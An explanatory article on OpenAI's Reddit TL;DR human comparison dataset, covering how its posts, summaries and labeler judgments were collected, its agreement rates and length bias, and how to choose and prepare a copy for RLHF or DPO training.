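# The Reddit TL;DR Human Comparison Dataset

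## How the posts, summaries and human judgments were collected

The Reddit TL;DR human comparison dataset contains human judgments about short summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI released it in 2020 with a paper on training language models to write better summaries, and it is now commonly used to test methods that train models on human preferences. The paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), reports 64,832 comparisons, though the public files contain more.

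Each comparison record contains a Reddit post, two summaries of it, and a judgment of which summary is better, made by a labeler whom OpenAI had hired and trained. The labeler has to decide which summary better serves someone who will never read the post. Often one of the two is the reference summary, the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") that the post's author wrote. The others come from language models. In an example from the paper, a 20-year-old man asks for tips the day before his first ever date, a bicycle ride to the beach. One model's summary omits that this is his first date. Another model's summary is longer and includes that fact, the bicycles and his nervousness.

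OpenAI wanted human judgments because the automatic alternative was poor. Researchers mostly scored summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. A summary can share many words with the reference and still get the story wrong. Stiennon and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which ROUGE correlated badly with human judgment. In their own results, the models that people preferred got slightly lower ROUGE scores than models trained only to imitate the references.

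Supervised fine-tuning further trains a language model to reproduce the reference summaries token by token (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Like ROUGE, the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym. It also rewards the model for imitating bad references along with good ones.

A reward model trained on the comparisons gives each summary a score that predicts which of two summaries people will prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a policy to produce summaries that score highly. A policy here is a source of summaries, usually a language model with fixed sampling settings. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that scores the model's summaries and updates the model in small, limited steps to make high-scoring summaries more likely. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy departs from the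 supervised model it started from, which discourages it from producing kinds of text that the reward model wasn't trained on.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) came later, in 2023, and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the rejected one, with the supervised model as the baseline. DPO is attractive because it needs less memory and computation than PPO. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) point out in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that PPO typically keeps three or four models in memory and has to generate new summaries throughout training.

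### Mining Reddit for posts and their summaries

The posts predate OpenAI's project and come from Webis-TLDR-17, a corpus that a group at Bauhaus-Universität Weimar built because nearly all the large English summarization corpora consisted of news. "TL;DR" began on the web as a complaint about other people's long posts. Writers then began adding it to their own posts, followed by a short summary, which gave the group a very large number of posts summarized by the people who wrote them.

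In *TL;DR*, Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017) started from 286 million submissions (the top-level posts that open a discussion) and about 1.66 billion comments, all from 2006 to 2016. They kept anything that contained "tl" and "dr" with at most three characters between them, ignoring matches inside web addresses. Because spellings varied widely, they looked through examples of the 100 most frequent variants and kept the 33 that reliably introduced a summary. They then removed bots, using a list from the Reddit community and checking by hand the accounts with "bot" in their names, because some Reddit users run bots that post automatic TL;DRs, which would have contaminated a corpus of human summaries.

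In the last step, the group split each post at the TL;DR marker into content and summary. They removed posts with more than one TL;DR and posts whose summary was not shorter than the content, but kept any other post with at least two words of content and one word of summary. That left 1,667,129 submissions and 2,377,372 comments, or about 4 million pairs. The group judged 95% of a random sample of 1,000 pairs to be correct.

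Völske and colleagues noticed that people sometimes use the TL;DR to ask a question or pass judgment instead of summarizing. In one of their examples, the poster describes a travel coffee kit and uses the TL;DR only to ask which grinder would fit inside the coffee maker. As a rough test for real summaries, they checked whether each TL;DR shared a noun phrase with the rest of the text, and only 966,430 pairs passed, about a quarter. They consider this a lower bound, because a good paraphrase may repeat none of the original's nouns. Still, the reference summaries in this data are whatever posters chose to write as a TL;DR, so a model that beats them has not necessarily beaten a careful human summarizer.

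Sources give different sizes for the corpus. The 2017 paper gives 4 million pairs, the corpus page of Webis, the research group behind it, gives 3,848,330, and Webis slides from 2019 round the figure down to 3 million, which OpenAI also uses. The download page for Webis' *tldr-17* on the data-sharing site Hugging Face is tagged CC BY 4.0, a licence that allows reuse with attribution, but the licensing section in the longer description of the corpus is empty.

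### OpenAI's filters

OpenAI chose Reddit posts as training data over CNN/Daily Mail, the more common choice for summarization projects in 2020, because copying works too well on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with bullet-point highlights. OpenAI's labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary, and an existing model that copied heavily from the articles already surpassed the references. Simple copying did badly on Reddit posts, which seldom open with their main point.

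The Weimar corpus contained too much unsuitable material for the purpose, so OpenAI's researchers cut it down in two stages, starting by filtering the posts. They compared the text of the posts and deleted nearly 20,000 exact duplicates. They extracted the TL;DRs again using their own, more careful rules. They kept only top-level posts and discarded all comments, which accounted for more than half of the original pairs. From these they took only posts in 29 subreddits (Reddit's topical forums) that a general reader could follow, on subjects such as relationships, personal finance, pets and running. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships.

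The researchers also removed posts whose titles began with some variant of "Edit" or "Update", since these usually continue an earlier post and make little sense without it. They removed posts on certain topics, including graphic sex and suicide. Finally, they removed posts with bodies longer than 512 tokens, which would not fit in their models' input. This left 287,790 posts. The researchers could use this larger set for reinforcement learning because PPO requires posts to summarize but no human summaries to imitate.

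The second stage filtered the reference summaries, which supervised fine-tuning needs. OpenAI removed those that began with "Edit", "Update" or "P.S.", which add to a post rather than summarize it, and those with too much profanity. It then kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens, partly because summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. The other reason was that longer summaries can include more information, so comparing a model fairly with a human writer requires texts of similar length. OpenAI's reinforcement-learning models tended to write close to the upper limit, and without a lower limit on the references, the two sets of summaries would have overlapped too little in length to separate quality from length afterwards.

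The filter kept 123,169 of the 287,790 posts, along with their summaries, and OpenAI held out about 5% of these for validation. OpenAI later scored the discarded summaries with its reward model, which rated them about 1.6 times less likely to win a comparison. Length may explain some of that gap, which weakens it as evidence for the filter. OpenAI reports that its labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the reward model was trained on their judgments.

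### Where the summaries came from

OpenAI then collected pairs of summaries for people to judge. It did this in batches throughout the project, using the models available at the time. The first supervised model had 750 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Later models had 1.3 billion, and OpenAI eventually added models with 6.7 billion.

Once the OpenAI researchers had a reward model, they could also produce summaries that it scored highly. The easier method was best-of-N sampling, in which they took N summaries from a supervised model, scored each one, and kept the one with the highest score. They used values of N from 8 to 512. They also trained policies with PPO, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the supervised model while others moved far from it.

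After each round, the researchers trained a new reward model on every label collected so far. The first was trained on about 10,800 comparisons, the second on about 41,900, the third on about 47,100 and the last on nearly 65,000. The researchers had no systematic plan for choosing policies. They say they picked what seemed best at the time, and that a simpler and more orderly scheme would probably have reproduced their results.

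Each record lists the policy behind each summary. The label "ref" marks the reference summaries, which the posters wrote themselves, and "sup1" and "sup2" mark the two earliest supervised models. Huang and colleagues counted every pairing of policies in the training split, the part of the release that people use to fit models, and found 47. Four of these pairings account for more than half of the comparisons.

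| Pairing in the released training split | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference summary and sup2 | 18,065 | 19.5% |
| sup2 and sup2 | 16,273 | 17.5% |
| Reference summary and sup1 | 7,947 | 8.6% |
| sup1 and sup1 | 7,653 | 8.2% |
| The other 43 pairings | 42,920 | 46.2% |
| All | 92,858 | 100% |

The four largest pairings account for 49,938 comparisons. Across all 47 pairings, 47% of comparisons were between two summaries from the same policy, 41% were between a reference summary and a model's, and 12% were between summaries from two different models. Two summaries from the same model tend to differ in small ways, which makes them the hardest to judge.

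Because of this mix, a reward model trained on this split learns mostly from summaries written by Reddit users and by two small, early models. The split also includes more strongly optimized summaries from two PPO policies, one of which had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the other. These policies supply 12,304 comparisons, each between two summaries from the same policy. The split has no summaries from the policies that OpenAI trained against its last reward model, because that reward model was trained on these comparisons before those policies existed.

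### The labelers and their instructions

OpenAI had collected human judgments of summaries once before, but the labels were flawed. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), workers from the labeling company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries, and a model was trained on 60,000 of these choices. On Reddit posts, 71% of the model's sentences were copied whole from the post. The labelers still preferred its output to the reference summary for 96% of posts, and the first three sentences of the post to the reference for 97%.

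Part of the explanation is innocent. The instructions ran to a few lines. They asked for a useful summary that stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and they warned against information that was not in the text. Nothing in them discouraged copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate: when the researchers checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries themselves, 26 contained only statements that the post supported, against 8 of 30 for a supervised model. But this does not explain why labelers would rank copied sentences so far above what the poster wrote. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking mainly for copied text, which takes little time, and concluded that the labels measured something other than the quality they had in mind. The researchers' own choices matched a labeler's only 38% of the time, where random picking would give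 25%. (That is the figure in the paper's table. The running text has 46%, which the table lists as the rate among labelers.)

In 2019 OpenAI trained the model while it was still collecting labels, so Scale AI had to return them almost immediately. By the time Scale AI's checks identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that worker's labels. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in large batches instead. OpenAI did so in 2020, which gave the researchers time to inspect the labels between rounds of training.

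The researchers also took over managing the labelers. Before hiring at scale, they compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early labelers, and wrote instructions based on what they learned. They then recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. OpenAI says it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removes one reason to hurry. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who met minimums for both speed and agreement with the researchers.

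The new instructions were far longer. They explained what Reddit is, translated its slang, and walked through a worked example. A good summary, they said, is a shorter text that has the essence of the original and tries to accomplish the same purpose. They then listed six qualities, with more weight on those near the top:

1. Essence: the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity: it is easy to read and expresses its ideas clearly.
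3. Accuracy: it contains the same information as the post.
4. Purpose: it serves the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice.
5. Concision: it is short and to the point.
6. Style: it reads like the original.

Labelers had no formula for trading one quality against another. They were expected to learn how through practice and feedback, and some cases remained hard. In one post, a woman dreads shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who left when she was 14, and worries that she will offend her future mother-in-law by crying. One summary covers both the dress and her troubles with the bridal party, but describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never quite says. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and giving offence. The written order of priorities puts essence above accuracy, which favours the broader summary, but four labelers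 chose that one and three chose the accurate one.

In each comparison, labelers first read the summaries without seeing the post and wrote down what they took them to mean. OpenAI called this a naive interpretation. The notes exposed ambiguity that people overlook after reading the post, when they fill the gaps in a muddled summary without noticing. Labelers then read the post and compared the summaries on a 9-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

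Most comparisons were judged by a single labeler, because OpenAI preferred more comparisons to more opinions on each. To monitor quality, it drew 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool. The researchers used the overlap to measure agreement and showed labelers where they had differed from others. The researchers also sometimes did the task themselves and compared their answers with the labelers'. Labelers could raise difficult cases in a shared chat room, at office hours or in video calls. OpenAI kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

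Labelers' standards could also have shifted gradually as people joined, left or grew used to the work. To check for this, the researchers included comparisons between reference summaries and the supervised model's summaries in most batches, and tracked how often labelers preferred the references. That rate stayed roughly steady.

Labelers now agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, so the new procedure worked by the measure on which the 2019 one had failed. Its effect on copying is harder to isolate, because the published excerpt of the instructions still contains nothing about copying and OpenAI had also changed the training. Every 2020 policy started from a supervised model, and when Ziegler and colleagues started from one, whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts fell to 6% even with the old labelers. The baselines give better evidence about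 the labelers. In 2019 labelers rated the opening sentences of a post far above its author's TL;DR, while the 2020 labelers rated simple copying poorly on the same kind of material. The filters had also improved the reference summaries, so better labeling may not explain all of that reversal.

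## Quality problems in the posts and judgments

The judgments are noisy. When two labelers judge the same pair of summaries, they choose differently more than a quarter of the time, and so do two of the researchers who designed the task. Two people guessing at random would disagree half the time. Stiennon and colleagues give several agreement rates, each for a different set of comparisons.

### How often the judges agree

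| Judges | What they compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | Pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model | 77% ± 2 |
| Two researchers | Pairs from the same model | 73% ± 4 |
| Labeler and researcher | Reward model's training data (estimate) | 73% ± 3 |
| Two labelers | Reward model's training data | 72% |
| Labeler and researcher | Final tests of models against reference summaries | 73% ± 3 |
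| Two labelers | The same final tests | 73% ± 2 |
| Two labelers | Pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model | 60% ± 6 |

The margins are one standard error. OpenAI's headline figure of 77% comes from the subset where the researchers had done the most labeling. The 73% estimate is more useful for someone training on the data, because it averages over all the labelers, weighted by how many comparisons each made. The agreement rates between labelers and researchers exclude comparisons on which either judge was indifferent, which probably raises the rates a little.

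Agreement varied with the labeler's skill and the difficulty of the comparison. Stiennon and colleagues reported about 65% agreement for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons, which were between two fairly random samples from one reinforcement-learning policy. Agreement was about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest comparisons, which were between a supervised model's summary and the reference. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% to 80% of the time on the same kinds of comparison, but about 95% of the time where they had discussed the cases. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from details that one judge missed, though people who discuss a case also feel some pressure to agree.

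The top two rows do not show that labelers were more reliable than researchers. Their margins overlap, and the rates most likely come from different comparisons, some easier than others. On pairs from that same supervised model, labelers agreed with each other only 68.6% of the time, and they agreed with researchers more often than either group agreed among themselves. That could not happen if everyone had judged the same comparisons and erred independently.

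Most comparisons have only one label, so they don't show whether labelers would disagree. Where enough labelers had judged the same comparison, OpenAI took the majority choice of three. The majority choice agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler.

A short calculation, which is not OpenAI's, gives an idea of how reliable one label is. Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better, that every judge picks it with the same probability *p*, that judges err independently, and that all comparisons are equally hard. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

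*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.72, which gives *p* ≈ 0.83.

If three judges are each independently right with probability *p* = 0.83, their majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.92. The majority would agree with another judge of the same reliability about 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 78% of the time, close to the 77% that OpenAI observed.

Comparisons are not all equally hard. At the opposite extreme, judges might all agree on 44% of them and choose at random on the other 56%. Two judges would again agree 72% of the time, but a majority of three would do no better than one labeler. OpenAI's result is much closer to what equal difficulty would produce, although it comes from a subset and has no stated margin of error. A reward model that always identified the better summary would match single labels about 83% of the time if all comparisons were equally hard and 72% of the time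 at the opposite extreme, so an accuracy in the seventies on data like this may be near the maximum.

Annotators agree on some comparisons much more than on others. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found one where 22 votes split 11 to 11. In both summaries, the writer asks whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip across the US or go somewhere new, and in one the writer also asks for the best route. There may be no right answer as to which is better. In another comparison, all 22 votes went to a summary in which the writer explains that her boyfriend still lives with his wife, though they are separated, and that her own friends don't support her. The losing summary leaves out the separation and garbles the part about the friends.

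### What the confidence values mean

Many labels come with a confidence value from 1 to 9, which is easy to misread. It is the labeler's answer on the 9-point preference scale that Stiennon and colleagues used, where 1 is a confident choice of the first summary, 9 is a confident choice of the second, and 4 and 6 are near ties.

Huang and colleagues took 1 to mean very low confidence, and were puzzled that their reward models did so well there. These are the shares of validation comparisons on which two of their models chose the same summary as the labeler:

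| Confidence value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 1 billion parameters | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.635 | 0.580 | 0.563 | 0.568 | 0.609 | 0.694 |
| Model with 6.9 billion parameters | 0.795 | 0.718 | 0.674 | 0.589 | 0.581 | 0.655 | 0.704 | 0.765 |

Accuracy is high at both ends of the scale and lowest in the middle, and the value 5 never appears. This pattern is unsurprising if both ends indicate high confidence, since it would mean the models matched the labelers most often when the labelers were sure.

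Stiennon and colleagues do not define the confidence scale in the notes they published with the data. Their one sample comparison has a choice of 1 (the second summary, counting from 0) and a confidence of 8. That fits a scale running from the first summary at the low end to the second at the high end, but it also fits one where higher values simply mean more confidence. The files allow a quick check, since the first kind of scale would pair values below 5 with choice 0 and values above 5 with choice 1.

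The distance from 5 shows how confident a label is, so a filter for confident labels should keep values of 1 to 3 as well as 7 to 9. Keeping only 7 and above would discard every confident preference for the first summary and leave only comparisons that the second one won. A 7 from one labeler also may not mean the same as a 7 from another. OpenAI set a separate threshold for each labeler, at the point where it expected 80% agreement with the researchers, and used only labels above it when choosing between reward models.

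### Preference for longer summaries

Labelers preferred longer summaries only slightly. Huang and colleagues found that the median length was 32 tokens for preferred summaries and 30 for rejected ones. Some summaries were as long as 169 tokens, because OpenAI applied its 48-token limit to the reference summaries used for supervised training but not to every summary in the comparisons.

A cleaner test of the preference for length compares summaries from the same model, so that differences in quality between models don't affect the result. Stiennon and colleagues found that always picking the longer summary in such pairs would match the labelers' choices 54% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. It would match the researchers' choices 55.5% of the time, so the preference isn't limited to the hired labelers. It isn't clearly a fault, since the instructions put capturing the essence well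 above being concise.

The reward models sometimes favored longer summaries more than the labelers did. On pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, labelers chose the longer summary 55.8% of the time, while OpenAI's two final reward models scored it higher 62.0% and 59.8% of the time. Pairs from the small supervised model showed no such gap.

OpenAI also had labelers edit summaries to improve them, then asked other labelers to compare the versions without knowing which one was edited. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (Those figures are from the paper's main text. A table in its appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the edit lengthened the summary, the figures were 88.6% for people and 89.2% for the model. The reward model therefore undervalued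 good cuts. People also preferred lengthening edits more often than shortening ones, perhaps because adding a missing fact usually improves a summary more than trimming does.

Another of OpenAI's tests also suggests a preference for longer summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the reference summary above the first two sentences of the post 73.8% of the time, but above the first three sentences only 56.4% of the time. The third sentence also adds information, so length may not account for the whole drop.

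### Narrow topics, weak references and offensive posts

The posts cover a narrow range of topics. Of OpenAI's filtered training posts, 54% come from r/relationships, 13% from r/AskReddit and 7% from r/relationship_advice. Only 114 of the more than 116,000 posts come from r/Cooking.

The smaller reward model may have learned to favor summaries that ask for advice, even when the post doesn't. Stiennon and colleagues took reference summaries from r/tifu, where people tell embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the added question higher about 66% of the time, probably because so many of the other posts do ask for advice. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored it higher only about 26% of the time.

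OpenAI answers the concern about topics by saying that its models also worked on news. The larger reward model had trained only on Reddit posts, but it agreed with labelers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, nearly as often as the labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). This is good evidence that the model had learned something general about summaries. But OpenAI's own labelers also judged the news summaries, so the test doesn't show that the model would suit a different group of readers.

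The reference summaries are often mediocre. When OpenAI's labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality, they gave a 7 to only 23% of the references. They gave a 7 to 20% of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, which had learned to imitate the references, and to 45% of those from the RLHF model of the same size.

The sample comparison in the notes from Stiennon and colleagues shows how a weak reference summary can still be preferred. A driver asks about Dutch law after a collision and wants an investigation into how fast the other car was going. After reading only the poster's own TL;DR, the labeler wrote "Unclear what happened." The labeler still chose it, with a confidence of 8, over a summary from one of OpenAI's PPO policies that misreported the two or three meters the car slid as "2-3m damage".

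OpenAI didn't commission a large set of careful summaries to replace the references. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair comparison would have required about as much labeler time for writing summaries as they had spent on judging them, and that this was too expensive. Their results therefore don't show how well a model trained on good human summaries would have done.

Some of the posts are also offensive or prejudiced, since Reddit users wrote them with little moderation and OpenAI's topic filters removed only certain subjects. OpenAI warns that models trained on them can produce biased or offensive summaries, and recommends studying the possible harms before deploying such a model to users. Gooding and Mansoor add that many posts are highly sensitive and that their writers never gave explicit permission for this use. Neither paper estimates how many posts are affected.

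### Who the labelers were

OpenAI hired roughly 80 labelers, and 21 of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Stiennon and colleagues report that 45% of the respondents were American and 30% Filipino, with the rest divided equally among South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India. About 62% were women, two thirds were under 40, and most had a university degree. The respondents may not be representative of the other three quarters of the labelers.

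The survey also counts each labeler once, though some made far more comparisons than others. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) uses only the training comparisons between two summaries from supervised models, and reports how many the most active labelers made. The top 10 made 23,299, which is 61% of the 38,065 made by the top 40. A reward model trained on these comparisons would learn any unusual standards those 10 had.

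Every comparison includes an anonymous labeler ID, so researchers can look for differences between labelers. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, trained personalized reward models for five of the most prolific labelers. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, instead trained a small set of shared scoring functions and gave each labeler personal weights for combining them. A few comparisons are then enough to set a new labeler's weights. *LoRe* reports better predictions of individual preferences across several datasets. The 2024 study with the top 10 and top 40 labelers is weaker evidence about real differences, because it simulated the conflict between a majority and a minority of labelers.

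Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used this data to test whether grouping labelers by preference improves reward models. They counted 53 labelers in the training split and 63 in the validation split, with 40 in both. They sorted 21 labelers into two groups by learned preferences and trained a reward model for each group. These models chose the labeler's preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on everybody.

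All three models were barely better than guessing, although the authors conclude that grouping helps. Huang and colleagues' smallest reward model, of similar size, reached about 63% on the validation data. Models that have hardly learned the task provide little evidence about how labelers differ, and a gap of one point could easily be chance. The groups also look unstable. When the researchers used 16 numbers instead of 8 to represent each labeler, the highest reported similarity between two labelers fell from 0.80 to 0.45, and the pairs reported as most alike changed too.

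### Whether filtering helps

Discarding doubtful labels generally made OpenAI's reward models less accurate. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful for training a reward model than high-confidence ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the labelers who agreed least with the others did not help either, although OpenAI had already dismissed its worst performers by then, so this result applies to a partly selected group.

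Gooding and Mansoor studied which comparisons to choose when only a few can be used for training. From the comparisons that several people had judged, they built four training sets of 2,000 each. One had the highest agreement between judges, one had the lowest, one matched the distribution of agreement in the original data, and one was chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

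The set with a spread of agreement produced the most accurate model. The random set also did well, and the low-agreement set was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. For relevance (whether a summary picks out the important content), the correlation was 0.74 with the spread set, 0.51 with the high-agreement set and 0.09 with the low-agreement set. But the high-agreement model did best on factual consistency, with a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.35 for the spread set.

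Their explanation is that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and a model trained only on such pairs learns to spot obvious faults. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show that balancing levels of agreement beats random choice, because few comparisons had repeat judgments and so the random set came out much like the balanced one. The results don't contradict OpenAI's, since a near tie may add a little to a much larger collection even if it is a poor use of one of only 2,000 places.

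In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much wrong labels hurt the final policy. They trained a large reward model on the human comparisons and treated its preferences as the truth. A smaller supervised model generated new pairs of summaries, the reward model labeled them, and the researchers corrupted a chosen share of the labels before training with DPO. They scored the trained policy by how often the reward model preferred its summaries to the supervised model's.

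When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the trained policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the policy still won more than half the time. If human labels here are wrong about 17% of the time, as the calculation above suggests, the dataset is well inside the range where noise does limited damage. The experiment is only a rough guide, since the same reward model both defined the correct labels and evaluated the results. Gao and colleagues also found that a stronger KL penalty did not protect against noise, and that filtering by confidence helped only against certain kinds of noise.

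More recent methods filter out suspect labels during training. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) match labels to the reward model's predictions on similar texts and leave out a set share of the data where the match is worst. They report better reward models than earlier methods produced, and estimate that between 1.4% and 47.8% of labels are suspect in five other preference datasets. On the TL;DR dataset, such a method might remove difficult but correct judgments along with the mistakes, because both look inconsistent with what the model has learned from easier comparisons.

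## Choosing a copy and preparing it for training

Some copies of the dataset omit fields needed to analyze labelers, confidence or policies, but OpenAI's own files include them all. These files are in two directories, one for comparisons and one for ratings of single summaries. Labelers rated the single summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality, accuracy, coverage (how much of the important content the summary includes) and coherence (how easily it reads on its own). For example, the reference summary of a news story about the footballer Moussa Sissoko got 5 for accuracy, 2 for coherence and 3 overall from one labeler. A separate set of files contains the filtered Reddit posts and their reference summaries, without human judgments.

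### What a comparison record contains

OpenAI stores the comparisons in text files with one record per line and divides them by batch, the round in which it sent them to labelers. Stiennon and colleagues published the record about the collision in the Netherlands as their sample.

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| info | Post t3_2vwp1w in r/legaladvice | The post's ID, subreddit, title and full text |
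| summaries | One from "sup4_ppo_rm3_kl10", one from "ref" | Each summary's text, its policy and the labeler's note |
| choice | 1 | The preferred summary, counting from 0 |
| worker | A string of 30 letters and digits | The labeler's anonymous ID |
| batch | batch9 | The round of labeling |
| split | train | "train", "valid1" or "valid2" |
| extra | Confidence 8 | The answer on the 9-point preference scale, if recorded |

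Each policy name describes how the policy was trained. For example, "sup4_ppo_rm3_kl10" started from the supervised model sup4, was trained with PPO against the reward model rm3, and ended at a KL divergence of about 10 from sup4. Each note is the labeler's naive interpretation of the summary, but labelers could edit their notes after seeing the post, so a note doesn't always reflect what the summary conveyed on its own.

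Some training records have no confidence value. Huang and colleagues describe it as optional in the training split and always present in validation. A sample record from batch 4 in Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx* and one from batch 5 in its *Implementing RLHF* both have an empty "extra" field. Anyone who filters the training data by confidence has to decide what to do with such records. Dropping them would discard early labels regardless of how sure the labelers were.

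### Training, validation and news

OpenAI used the validation posts marked valid1 to choose between models during development and kept those marked valid2 for its final evaluations. Someone training a new reward model should likewise tune settings on valid1 and report accuracy on valid2, because accuracy measured on the posts used for tuning will be slightly too high.

The batch number is not a substitute for the split field. OpenAI's notes place the training data in batches 3 to 10 and describe later batches as mostly evaluation, but Huang and colleagues report validation results for batches 6 to 10 as well. (The notes call batches 3 to 10 the training data for "sup4". That is a supervised model, which learns from reference summaries, so they probably mean the last reward model, rm4.)

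A small share of the validation comparisons, 2,284 in all, are about news articles from CNN/Daily Mail. Of these, 1,410 compare two summaries from the same model, which OpenAI had trained on news. The news comparisons are evaluation data only, since *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's announcement of the project, describes all the training from human feedback as using Reddit posts. They are easy to include by accident because they all have the label valid2, but their batch names contain "cnndm", so they are also easy to remove or score separately.

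### Copies on Hugging Face

Most people download the data from Hugging Face instead of OpenAI's storage. Hugging Face hosts the full copy under OpenAI's name, two copies from CarperAI, a non-profit group that worked on RLHF, and two for TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning and preference data.

| Copy | Rows | Contents of each row | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
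| `openai/summarize_from_feedback` | 92,858 training; about 86,000 validation, including news | All the fields in OpenAI's comparison records | Studying labelers, confidence or policies; careful evaluation |
| `CarperAI/openai_summarize_comparisons` | About 260,000 in all | Prompt, chosen summary, rejected summary | Quick training of a reward model or DPO policy |
| `CarperAI/openai_summarize_tldr` | 116,722 training; 6,447 validation; 6,553 test | Prompt and reference summary | Supervised fine-tuning; prompts for PPO |
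| `trl-lib/tldr` | About 130,000 in all | Prompt and reference summary (the "completion") | The same, with TRL |
| `trl-lib/tldr-preference` | About 179,000 in all | Comparisons, normally a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer in TRL | DPO or reward models with TRL |

Two of the five copies contain no human judgments. CarperAI's *openai_summarize_tldr* and `trl-lib/tldr` are both versions of OpenAI's filtered posts, and a method that learns from preferences cannot use them alone. The description of the second, Hugging Face's *TL;DR Dataset*, links to `tldr.py`, the script that produced it from OpenAI's files. OpenAI's paper reports 123,169 filtered posts, which is the total of the training and validation splits in these copies and excludes the 6,553 test posts.

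CarperAI's version of the comparisons is convenient because it replaces the choice field with a chosen and a rejected summary. But it omits the labeler, the policies, the confidence value and the notes, so a user can't remove near ties, compare labelers or find out which kinds of summary a reward model misjudges.

The copy also has more rows than expected. Weights & Biases reports 92,858 training comparisons and 83,797 validation comparisons, or 176,655 in total, but the copy has about 260,000 rows. The difference is almost exactly 83,797, so the copy probably contains the validation comparisons twice under different split names. Anyone who merges its splits should remove duplicates first.

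Hugging Face lists 179,000 rows for `trl-lib/tldr-preference`, which matches the combined total of 178,939 training, validation and news comparisons. Without the news comparisons, the total would round to 177,000, so a user who wants only Reddit posts should check this copy for news articles and filter out any they find.

For research, the full OpenAI copy is the safest choice. Converting it to a prompt with two summaries takes a few lines of code, but recovering the fields missing from a simplified copy requires matching its text to the original.

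### Two different counts

Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 comparisons, and OpenAI's notes on the files give the same number. The released training split has 92,858, which is 43% more. Validation data can't explain the gap, since neither count includes it. The paper also lists how many labels from each pairing of policies went into the last reward model, so readers can see where the extra rows are.

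| Pairing | Labels listed in the paper | Rows in the release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summary and sup2 | 12,779 | 18,065 | +41% |
| sup2 and sup2 | 11,346 | 16,273 | +43% |
| Reference summary and sup1 | 5,404 | 7,947 | +47% |
| sup1 and sup1 | 5,386 | 7,653 | +42% |
| Reference summary and best-of-8 from sup4 | 393 | 406 | +3% |
| sup4_6b and sup4_6b | Not listed | 5,614 | New |

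A fifth of the surplus comes from one new pairing, between two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model. Most of the rest comes from pairings already in the paper's list, and the early ones grew far more than some of the later ones.

OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in the paper or the notes. Repeat judgments may account for it, since labelers shared a pool of questions and some comparisons have many votes. But the paper's list counts labels, so it should already include repeats. OpenAI may instead have released labels that it didn't use in training, such as those from labelers it had dismissed. Counting the distinct combinations of post and summary pair in the release would test whether repeats are the cause. If there are about 65,000, or about 70,000 with the new pairing, repeats probably explain most of the difference.

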